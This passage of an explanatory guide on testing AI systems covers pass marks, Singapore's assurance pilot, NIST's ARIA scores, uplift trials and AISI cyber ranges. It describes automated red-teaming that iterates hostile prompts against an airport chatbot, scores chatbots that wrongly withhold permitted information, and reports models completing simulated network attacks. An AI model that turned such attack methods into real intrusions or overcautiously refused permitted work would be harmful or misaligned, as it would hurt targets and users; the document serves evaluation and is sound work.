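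These bounds all assume independent trials. If the 300 conversations are 30 questions in ten wordings each, the assistant may get all ten versions of a question right for the same reason. In the extreme case where the wording never matters, the shop has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. Running the same questions ten times has the same drawback, because repetition shows how consistent the assistant is but doesn't test it on new kinds of customer.

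If a developer changes the instructions until the assistant passes 50 particular cases, passing them is no longer evidence of how it will handle other conversations. The shop needs to retest it on new cases that the developer hasn't seen.

The test conversations must also resemble real ones. Attackers choose their messages deliberately and keep trying. If each attempt to trick the assistant has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For deliberate attacks, IMDA suggests also measuring how many messages it takes to get an unsafe response.

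### Setting the pass mark

IMDA rejects a single pass mark for all systems, because a wrong answer from a medical chatbot can do far more harm than one from a poetry app. It divides thresholds into absolute and comparative ones.

Some failures are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise. IMDA calls the thresholds for these *hard gates*, and its examples include content that breaks the law and harmful responses about self-harm. For the refund assistant, such failures might include showing one customer another's address or sending money to an account that isn't the buyer's. A single one blocks the launch until the shop fixes the fault and retests the system. Even 300 conversations without such a failure leave room for a failure rate of 1%. A limit outside the model, such as payment software that can only return money to the original card, gives much stronger protection than passing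 the test.

For the remaining failures, the shop can set the pass mark as an ordinary percentage. Litmus, a testing service from Singapore's government technology agency, has 1,600 prompts designed to draw unsafe or embarrassing answers from public-sector chatbots. Its default pass mark is 95% safe responses, which allows 80 failures. Most of the public never tries to provoke a chatbot, so a 5% failure rate on these prompts does not mean that 5% of ordinary conversations go wrong. Litmus also has hard gates, which apply whatever the total score. For example, a single response that gives harmful specialist advice calls for an investigation.

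A score just above the pass mark is weak evidence that the system's true success rate meets it. A system that scores 96% on 200 independent prompts could easily have a true rate of 94%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 95%, the shop could allow at most four failures, which is a score of 98%.

When an absolute figure doesn't make sense, IMDA suggests comparing the system with human staff, similar products, the underlying model or an earlier version. Comparisons with an earlier version are easiest to interpret when both versions answer the same questions. Suppose the old assistant fails 40 of 500 questions and the new one fails 35. The new version may have fixed 20 old failures and introduced 15 new ones, and chance could easily produce that difference of five. The shop should read the 15 new failures before launching the new version, because one of them may fall under a hard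 gate.

Human staff are a natural standard for a system that takes over their work, but the same error rate can have different consequences. An assistant that misapplies a rule will repeat the mistake in every similar conversation until somebody notices, while employees rarely all misunderstand a rule in the same way. Matching the staff's performance may also be too low a standard if the old process was bad.

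IMDA allows organisations to adjust a pass mark after testing. They might tighten it if the harm turns out to be worse than expected, or relax it if another safeguard would catch the errors, such as staff approval of every payment over £50. The shop should record the reason for any change, because a manager who is eager to launch can easily find a reason to relax the mark.

Testing software can hide these decisions. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to run some of the kit's tests in Moonshot, a free testing tool. The user picks the number of prompts, a language model judges the answers, and Moonshot turns the score into a grade from A to E. An A from 30 prompts looks the same as an A from 300, although the larger test is much stronger evidence.

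### The Global AI Assurance Pilot and Sandbox

Much of the kit's practical advice comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched in February 2025. The pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. They came from Singapore and eight other places and worked in ten industries.

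According to the pilot's main report, each application had to be live or about to go live, and an outside firm had to test the whole application rather than only the model inside it. The applications included an airport assistant, a tool for investigating money laundering, a bank's internal chatbot, a customer-service chatbot and a system that summarised medical reports.

Changi Airport's assistant, AskMax, answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. According to IMDA, the testing firm Prism Eval used a program that wrote hostile prompts, scored the replies with a language model and revised the prompts to make the next attack more effective. The airport and the firm chose six categories of bad behaviour, including misinformation, hate, illegal activities and violence. This approach can find weaknesses that nobody would have thought to include in a fixed test.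 But because the program keeps searching until an attack works, its success rate doesn't measure how often ordinary travellers get a bad answer. IMDA also says future tests would benefit from more attack techniques specific to the setting.

IMDA and the foundation found that experts in the field were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to a report carried by EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. Applications that combine a model with existing data and software can also fail in more places. IMDA adds that good test data is often hard to get because an organisation's data may be incomplete, inconsistent or badly organised.

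The pilot is better evidence about how to run such tests than about how safe deployed systems are. Its 17 cases are not a random sample, and a failure rate for medical summaries has little in common with one for an airport chatbot. The organisers also wanted to help create a market for outside testing, so they had an interest in showing that outside testers are useful.

*What's next?* explains that the foundation set out to continue the work with new participants after the pilot. The result is the Global AI Assurance Sandbox (a programme for organisations, not an isolated test environment). According to an overview of the Sandbox, testing firms need to show experience with methods such as red teaming, automated graders and checks of those graders against human judgment. They must also be able to tell a test of an application from a test of its underlying model. The risks listed are hallucination,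 undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial prompts. Participants are also asked to consider safety, health, money and trust in their own setting, and money would be the main concern for the refund assistant.

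## What do tests with people show that tests of the system alone do not?

In a scripted test, the tester supplies the question and a grader scores the reply. Real customers have to work out what to ask, decide whether to believe the answer, and act on it. Suppose the refund assistant correctly tells a customer that she has 14 days to return a coat. She takes that to mean working days and posts the coat on day 17. A grader would mark the conversation as a success, but the customer wouldn't get her money back.

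Having people judge a system's finished work can change a result. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, maintainers, who decide what goes into a software project, would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that pass the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Tests in which people use the system themselves also cover what those people do.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

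NIST tried several kinds of test on the same chatbots in a pilot called ARIA 0.1. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, 2025). NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set out three levels of testing: red teaming, field testing and model testing, which uses a fixed list of prompts to confirm what an application can do.

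The scenarios are harmless stand-ins for more serious risks:

| Scenario | What the chatbot should do | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Protecting private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that fits a person's diet and preferences | Risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | Give accurate travel advice | Stating falsehoods with confidence |

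A proxy lets ordinary people attack a chatbot without anyone putting real secrets into it. The TV scenario also tests for excessive caution, because NIST counts it as a violation when a chatbot withholds information that it is allowed to share. But a good score on spoilers is only weak evidence about how well a chatbot protects private data, because a thief will try much harder to get a card number than a volunteer will to learn how a series ends, and a company can keep card numbers out of the model's reach altogether.

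Field testers began with a free session on any topic. They then used a chatbot for each scenario until they felt they had the information they needed, and filled in a questionnaire. Red teamers were instructed to make the chatbot break its rules, for instance by getting the travel planner to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu. Annotators separately labelled the conversations, including those from the scripted prompts.

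### How the ARIA scores are built

NIST converted the labels and questionnaire answers to a scale from 0 to 10, on which higher numbers mean more risk. It combined them in a *measurement tree*, where each score summarises the scores beneath it. The index at the top is called CoRIx, short for Contextual Robustness Index. NIST published results for three applications:

| Risk score | Travel planner | TV chatbot | Meal planner |
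|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

In every column the overall score equals the highest of the three above it. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, confirm that this is the rule. The top of the tree takes the maximum, while the lower levels take averages, with medians for some of the field-testing data. For the meal planner, the calculation is:

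Model testing: (9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95) ÷ 5 = 6.30

Red teaming: (3.74 + 3.05) ÷ 2 ≈ 3.39

Field testing: (3.56 + 2.03) ÷ 2 ≈ 2.80

Overall: the highest of 6.30, 3.39 and 2.80 = 6.30

The five numbers in the first line are the annotators' scores on five questions. In the next two lines, the first number comes from the annotators and the second from the people who used the chatbot.

Taking the maximum is well justified in safety work, since an average can hide a serious weakness. A plain average would have given the meal planner 4.16. But with the maximum, the three overall scores come from three different kinds of test. The travel planner's score comes from deliberate attacks, the TV chatbot's from ordinary use and the meal planner's from a script. The meal planner's overall score would still be 6.30 even if its developer improved it until field testers found no risk.

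The maximum of several noisy scores also tends to be too high, because the highest score is likely to be one that random error has raised. If all three levels had a true score of 3 and normally distributed measurement errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest measured score would average about 3.85.

### Why the meal planner did worse on the script

The meal planner's 6.30 comes from only eight scripted prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. One is a request for them "the more raw, the better". Several begin with phrases such as "Ok, thanks", which make sense only in a continuing conversation.

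Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible explanations for the gap between the script and the field test. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may struggle with isolated automated prompts, or the prompts and method may not reflect how people plan meals. The detailed scores count against the first explanation, at least as the main one. Annotators also labelled the field-test conversations, and on the same five questions they gave an average of

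(1.88 + 2.92 + 2.50 + 5.12 + 1.79) ÷ 5 = 2.84

With the same kind of judge and the same questions, the measured risk was less than half as high when real people wrote the messages as when they came from a script. The higher scripted score therefore more likely came from the script, or from how the model handled it, than from the judge. A developer who had only that score might have spent months fixing problems that users rarely encounter.

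The other two chatbots had the opposite pattern, with more risk once people were involved. Field testers of the TV chatbot gave it 5.00, the middle of the scale, for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. They gave it 0, the best possible score, for revealing spoilers, but annotators gave the field conversations 3.26 for broken rules. Part of the difference may be that someone who hasn't seen a series can't always recognise a spoiler. Similarly, a refund customer who doesn't know the law can't always tell whether the assistant has cheated them, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor way to find out.

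### The limits of the pilot

Only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers supplied the user ratings, and Greenberg and colleagues warn that the meal planner's high scores came from small samples. The trees don't include margins of error. NIST also says comparing the columns is not meaningful because each column covers a different application and task. The table therefore can't show that the meal planner is riskier than the travel planner.

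The annotators' standards may matter too. Annotators decided that a chatbot had broken its rules in 185 of the 630 definite verdicts (29%) that NIST labels non-calibrated and in 49 of the 267 (18%) that it labels calibrated. Calibration normally means getting annotators to apply a label in the same way, though the gap could also arise if the two sets of verdicts covered different conversations.

NIST matched the questions to the property it wanted to measure (validity and reliability) only after testing. It plans to do this at the design stage in future, and is working on weights for the questions and ways to express uncertainty. In September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of this kind of evaluation. NIST does not define thresholds or recommend particular metrics to outside evaluators, so an organisation still has to choose its own.

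ARIA also had no comparison group. Its field testers could say whether a meal plan was helpful, but nobody measured whether they would have eaten just as well with a cookbook. Measuring that would take an experiment in which some people don't use the system.

### Members of the public and medical chatbots

The clearest evidence that a system can do well alone and badly with people comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source it liked.

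Doctors helped write the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026). The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Task | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Choosing the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

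People who used a model did no better than the control group on either task. The models nearly always identified the condition when given the whole scenario, so gaps in their medical knowledge were not the main obstacle to naming it.

The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely. People often left out important details, and the models sometimes gave misleading or wrong answers. Reuters describes two participants who had the same symptoms of bleeding on the brain. One wrote of the "worst headache ever" and was advised to go to hospital, while the other wrote of a "terrible" headache and was advised to lie down in a dark room.

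For the refund assistant, a similar chain of events might look like this:

P(right outcome) = P(customer gives the facts) × P(assistant answers correctly) × P(customer acts on the answer)

Each probability is conditional on the step before it going well. With invented values of 70%, 95% and 60%, the customer gets the right outcome 40% of the time. A perfect model would raise that only to 42%, while clearer answers that lifted the last figure to 80% would raise it to 53%. A test of the assistant alone measures only the second probability, so a shop that relied on it would spend its money on the part with the least room for improvement.

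Bean and colleagues also tested language models acting as patients in place of people. These simulated patients named a relevant condition about 60% of the time. That is much closer to the rate for real users than the 94.9% the models achieved alone, but still far above it.

The participants were acting out a written scenario, and someone who is actually in pain may describe it better or worse. The models are also old, with GPT-4o having come out in May 2024, 21 months before the paper appeared. A newer model may ask more questions before it gives advice, and that could close much of the gap, but a higher score on a medical exam would not show that it had. The result is more useful as a warning about which step to test than as an estimate for today's chatbots.

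### An AI check on clinicians in Nairobi

A study at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, had a more encouraging result. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians who had access to AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o, with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. The tool read the clinician's notes during a visit and raised an alert when it found a possible mistake, and the clinician decided whether to change anything.

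Independent doctors then reviewed a sample of the records. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The paper estimates that using the tool across all of Penda's clinics would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000.

GPT-4o was also one of the models in the Oxford study, so a difference in models can't explain why one group benefited and the other didn't. The Kenyan clinicians knew which facts mattered and had already written them down. They also had the training to judge an alert, whereas a member of the public has to decide whether to call a headache "terrible" or the worst ever without knowing that the model's answer may depend on the wording. The studies also measured different outcomes, so they are not a controlled comparison of experts and novices.

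Penda also actively encouraged its clinicians to use the tool, and the paper treats this effort as necessary for the benefits. Another clinic that installed the same software but only announced it by email might benefit much less.

The evidence has weaknesses. OpenAI, which supplies the model, took part in the research and had an interest in a good result. The reviewing doctors judged care from the records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make care look better than it was. When the researchers contacted patients later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Fewer errors should eventually make patients healthier, but most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so only a very large study could detect the benefit.

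The number of visits also makes the study look more precise than it is, because each clinician saw many patients. Visits to the same clinician resemble each other, and statisticians correct for this with a *design effect*:

effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of cases, m is the number handled by each person, and ρ is how closely one person's cases resemble each other, from 0 to 1. If 20 of the shop's employees each settle 50 disputes and ρ is 0.1, the 1,000 disputes give as much information as about 170 independent ones. The shop would learn more from 40 employees settling 25 disputes each.

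### How uplift studies work and where they go wrong

The Oxford and Penda studies are both uplift studies, most of which are randomised trials. Researchers choose a task and a way to score it, randomly assign people to work with or without the system, and compare the average scores. Random assignment matters because enthusiasts would otherwise choose the AI, and they may differ from others in skill and motivation. The term "uplift" is slightly misleading, since some of these studies find that people do worse with AI.

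Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run such studies or were running one. Of the 16 studies they discussed, six were about biology and seven examined worst-case misuse. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

A study of 110 people can reliably detect only large effects. Suppose 55 employees work with an assistant and 55 without, and half of those without it settle a test dispute correctly. The assistant would have to raise that share by about 27 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise of five points would take about 3,100 people. "No significant difference" in a small study may mean only that the study was too small, and mistaking it for evidence of no effect is particularly dangerous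 when the question is whether AI helps people do harm.

People in the control group can usually get hold of AI easily. If 30% of the shop's control group secretly use a chatbot on their phones and 20% of the other group ignore the assistant, the two groups differ by only 50 points in their actual use:

measured effect = true effect × (80% − 30%)

If the phone chatbot works as well as the assistant, a true improvement of ten points would look like five, and the shop would need four times as many people to detect it. Banning AI in the control group would give a cleaner measurement, but if employees normally use AI, the result would not reflect how the office works now.

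Suppliers update their models, so some of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommend using one fixed version throughout a study. This keeps the experiment consistent, but the version being studied goes out of date sooner.

One researcher in the interviews complained that people confuse how well users work with AI now with how well they will work with it after several years of practice. A trial measures the first, but someone deciding whether to release a model may need to know the second. The Oxford participants used a chatbot only once, briefly. Regular users might learn which details to give, or they might become more trusting and check less. A longer trial could show which happens, but the model would probably be obsolete before the trial finished.

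Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, and three of the studies were unlikely ever to be made public. Companies may have learned quite different things from their own trials.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

In early 2025 METR tested whether AI made experienced open-source developers faster. It recruited 16 developers, who chose 246 tasks on projects they already worked on. METR then randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

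The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. That later estimate was off by nearly 40 percentage points, in the direction that would lead a company to buy more of the tool. Neither a coding benchmark nor a satisfaction survey would have revealed the slowdown.

The trial was much weaker evidence about developers in general. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated what repeated trials might find if effects varied between them as much as they do in medicine and economics. The plausible range ran from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking 193% more, and the probability of a slowdown was between 66% and 79%. The range assumes that the variation seen in other fields applies here, but it is still a good reason not to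 generalize from one trial of 16 people to all programming with AI.

### Why the second trial became unreliable

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR published the raw results and explained why readers should not rely on them.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
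|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers appeared to have gone from a slowdown to a speed-up, but both of the newer intervals include zero. The larger problem was which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take a person 20 hours.

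A few such tasks can greatly change the result. For example, a developer might have six ordinary tasks that each take two hours without AI and 10% less with it, plus one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it.

All seven tasks: 32 hours without AI, 12.8 with it, a saving of 60%

The six ordinary tasks: 12 hours without AI, 10.8 with it, a saving of 10%

If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the trial correctly measures a 10% saving on the remaining tasks. A larger sample selected the same way would measure that saving more precisely, but it still wouldn't measure the saving across all tasks.

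METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some did not finish the tasks on which AI was forbidden, and one finished none of them. Others had trouble saying how long a task took because they did something else while an agent worked. METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but its data were only very weak evidence of how much faster.

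This fault gets worse as the product improves, because people who depend on a system are less willing to give it up for a fair comparison. Those who do agree tend to be the ones who benefit least from it. The shop should therefore run its trial before employees come to rely on the assistant.

### Faster at which tasks?

Even a perfect trial has to specify what counts as faster, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. In May 2026 METR separated three quantities and gave reasons to expect them in this order:

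uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Old tasks are what someone would do in a day before AI was available, and new tasks are what the same person does in a day with it. The difference can be large. For example, a hypothetical employee at the shop spends seven hours a day on disputes and one on reports for suppliers before AI. AI doesn't help with the disputes but makes the reports ten times faster, so she now spends six hours on disputes and two on reports that would have taken 20 hours without AI.

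Uplift on old tasks: 8 ÷ (7 + 0.1) ≈ 1.13

Uplift on new tasks: (6 + 20) ÷ 8 = 3.25

The value of her work should have risen by a factor of between 1.13 and 3.25. With AI she could have done her old mix of work 1.13 times over, so if she chose a different mix, it was presumably worth at least that much. Before AI, she could have done only 8/26 of the new mix in eight hours, and she preferred the old one, so the new mix is worth at most 26/8, or 3.25, times as much. This assumes that she chooses sensibly and that doing twice as much of the same mix is worth twice as much. If her manager cares mainly about disputes, the true figure is near the bottom of the range.

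People's own estimates follow the same order. In another study that month, METR surveyed people about their use of AI. Respondents reported a median speed-up of about three times, but a median increase in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives the example of a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far longer but isn't important to the project. The developers of 2025 were so wrong about their own speed that even the lower figures need an independent check.

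### A fixed task with two AI models

In November 2026, METR tried a study design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes the pilot, in which every participant had the same task of making a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. METR randomly assigned each person to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 for eight hours of active human time.

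People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight:

speed-up = 8 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 1.8

This is the gain from replacing one AI model with another, so it is not comparable to the 19% slowdown of 2025, which was the difference between having AI and not having it. The pilot did not measure how much faster people were on this task with Opus 4.6 than with no AI. If they were 1.5 times faster, multiplying the two gains would give a speedup of 2.7 times over no AI.

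The fixed task removes one of the selection problems, since participants can't hold back the work AI does best. It also makes the result depend heavily on METR's choice of task. Making a script faster is unusually well suited to AI because there is a clear number to improve and quick feedback after each attempt. An agent can try many changes by itself, and the measured time includes only active human work. AI could speed up a research project much less if the main difficulty is deciding what to investigate.

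Even with a 1.8-fold speed-up, the final script could be nearly the same. The easy improvements in optimisation usually come first, so someone who matches the old eight-hour result after 4.4 hours may gain very little in the remaining 3.6. The speed-up matters to a company that pays by the hour, but one that cares only about the best result after a day's work needs to know the difference in final performance.

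The shop could use the same design to choose between two suppliers. Half its employees would settle a set of old disputes with one assistant and half with the other, and the shop would compare their time and mistakes. The shop would learn which assistant to buy, but not whether to buy one at all, because no employees would have worked without one.

### When a trial is worth the cost

Paying people is a large part of the expense. If METR's 246 original tasks took two hours each on average, the developers' pay at $150 an hour came to about $74,000, not counting researchers' salaries. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a cheaper routine. Engineers would complete 50 tasks of about an hour each with the latest AI, for roughly $10,000 per new model, or perhaps ten times that for experts in a valuable field. The saving comes partly from estimating how long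 the tasks would take without AI, which avoids the search for people willing to work without it. However, if the estimates were off by a factor of two, the uplift would be too.

Existing records are another inexpensive source of evidence. One of METR's notes uses 5,305 transcripts of its own staff working with a coding agent to put an upper bound on productivity gains. In another, Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must then make individual researchers more than twice as productive. That conversion from code merged to productivity depends entirely on the assumptions, whereas a trial can measure the change in productivity directly.

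Delay is harder to fix with money. At the pace of METR's latest time horizons, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete roughly triples in six months, which is a short time to recruit people, run a trial and publish it. METR's November pilot was quick by the standards of the field, but it covered a model that Anthropic had already followed with Fable 5.1. The Oxford Internet Institute compares user testing of medical chatbots to clinical trials of new drugs. The comparison is a good argument for testing before release, but chatbots, unlike drugs, may have changed by the time a trial ends.

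The speed-up measured in a trial probably stays accurate for one or two generations of models. Findings about people, such as their tendency to leave out important details or misjudge how much time they saved, should last longer. Even these can change as products improve, so an old trial is best used to decide what to check in the new system with a smaller study.

Trials are most useful where the result depends on what a person does with the system's output, and where a mistake could do serious harm. A medical chatbot for the public needs a trial much more than a program that sorts incoming emails into folders, because the chatbot's accuracy alone barely predicted whether people would reach the right decision. Researchers can't count severe and rare harms directly in a trial, so they use stand-ins, such as whether novices complete laboratory steps.

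The shop has an advantage over most researchers because it already has the participants. Once the assistant has passed its scripted tests and a small supervised pilot, the shop can offer it to a random half of the 10,000 customers who get in touch each month and send the rest to staff. If about 4% of customers normally complain, the shop can measure the difference in complaint rates between the two groups to within about 0.8 percentage points in one month. If the supplier replaces the model halfway through, the shop has two smaller trials of different systems, each with a margin of about 1.1 points, and only the second covers the assistant now in use.

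## How is the risk of severe harm estimated for a particular deployment?

The shop can compare complaint rates because complaints arrive every week. Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack that way, because such attacks are extremely rare and the point is to prevent them. Evaluators instead break the path to harm into steps, test the steps they can test safely, and rely on arguments about the rest.

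### From a threat model to an estimate

A *threat model* describes who might cause a harm, how they would do it and what stops them now. For the refund assistant, it might start with a thief who has little technical skill and wants customers' addresses. The login that protects the order records currently stops this thief. But the assistant can read those records, so the thief could get the addresses without the login by persuading the assistant to reveal them. The shop can prevent this by letting the assistant look up only the logged-in customer's orders.

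Developers of general models apply the same reasoning to much larger harms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how the industry body's members test for abilities that could help someone build weapons or attack computer networks.

A *relative assessment* compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on the relevant tests, the developer concludes that it is no more dangerous. A developer can also argue that a model about as capable as an older one is safe if it has the same safeguards. This method takes relatively little work, but small allowances add up. If "about as capable" allows an improvement of 5%, a model ten releases later could be 63% better (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) without failing a comparison. The method also can't show that a model is safe if it is more capable than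 all its predecessors. The Frontier Model Forum recommends it mainly for models behind the leading ones.

A *bottleneck assessment* starts with the step that stops most people. For example, if experts think would-be attackers lack laboratory skills, evaluators test whether the model helps novices do laboratory work. If the novices still fail, the developer can argue that the risk would be low even without safeguards. If they succeed, the developer can add safeguards or run a *threat simulation*, in which people act out a long stretch of the scenario with and without the model.

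The bottleneck argument depends on the experts having picked the right step. Attackers may lack something else, such as money or patience, or the model may suggest a route that avoids the difficult step.

### A laboratory trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the laboratory bottleneck directly. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus. Participants received safety training and a short course on using language models, but no instruction in the laboratory work.

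The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet without language models. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks:

| Group | Completed the core tasks |
|---|---|
| Internet and language models | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Internet only | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |

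Chance could easily explain a difference of one person. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it. Even if the models had doubled the rate, a trial of this size would probably have failed to detect the increase.

Other results suggest some benefit. People with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant, and they usually got further before failing. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

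Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. That fits the idea that novices mostly lacked practical technique, which is easier to learn by watching than by reading. In a study by another team, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices did written and programming tasks at a computer. Those tasks test whether models supply missing knowledge but provide little evidence about the practical work.

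The trial ended in August 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since then. The trial's upper limit of 2.62 therefore applies to the models of mid-2025, not to those of December 2026.

### Why passing a test does not give a probability of harm

Even a precise trial would supply only part of an estimate. The number of extra attacks that a model causes in a year is roughly

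extra attacks = N × g × (p₁ − p₀)

Here N is the number of people who seriously try, g is the share who get the model's help despite its safeguards, p₀ is their chance of success without the model, and p₁ is their chance with it. The expected harm also depends on how many people each attack would hurt.

Let N be 20, g 10% and p₀ 1%, all invented figures. If the model multiplies the chance of success by 1.4, then p₁ is 1.4% and

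extra attacks = 20 × 0.1 × 0.004 = 0.008 a year

That is one in 125 years, or one in about 31 years at the trial's upper limit of 2.62. But if 200 people try instead of 20, both rates are ten times higher, and a laboratory trial with volunteers cannot show whether N is 20 or 200. The model may also raise N by making an attack look easier to people who would otherwise not have tried.

Using the trial's ratio in this formula assumes that it also applies to real attacks. But the volunteers did only part of the work that an attack would need, and real attackers may have more skill or stronger motives. An explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a RAND study of attack planning in which differences in expertise probably affected success more than access to a language model did.

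Passing every such test is therefore evidence that p₁ is close to p₀ for people like the participants. To estimate whether the risk is 1% or one in a million, a regulator also needs intelligence about who is trying to cause harm and a judgment about how bad the harm would be if they succeeded.

### Cyber ranges from April to December 2026

Evaluators can simulate computer attacks more completely than biological ones. A *cyber range* is a copy of an organisation's network, built for testers to attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a model a goal and access to the network, then records how far the model gets.

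One of its ranges, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network with weak defences. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

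The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the range. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also solved a range that imitates an industrial control system. By December, AISI had tested models on a much harder network, Zero Energy.

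| Model | Range | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower (industrial) | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

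Ten runs are too few to measure success rates precisely. Three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so chance could explain the rise from three to six. The move from the weak network to the strong one is much better evidence of progress.

AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier ranges, it did not contain a deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

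The speed of progress makes this less surprising. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Its November estimate was eight months. At the February rate, that length would have more than doubled while the builders were at work. Commercial testers have had the same trouble. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, as saying that the company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

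### The conditions of the December test

The models received a goal and administrative control of the research part of the network, but no human help. They had to do original security research to reach the goal. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

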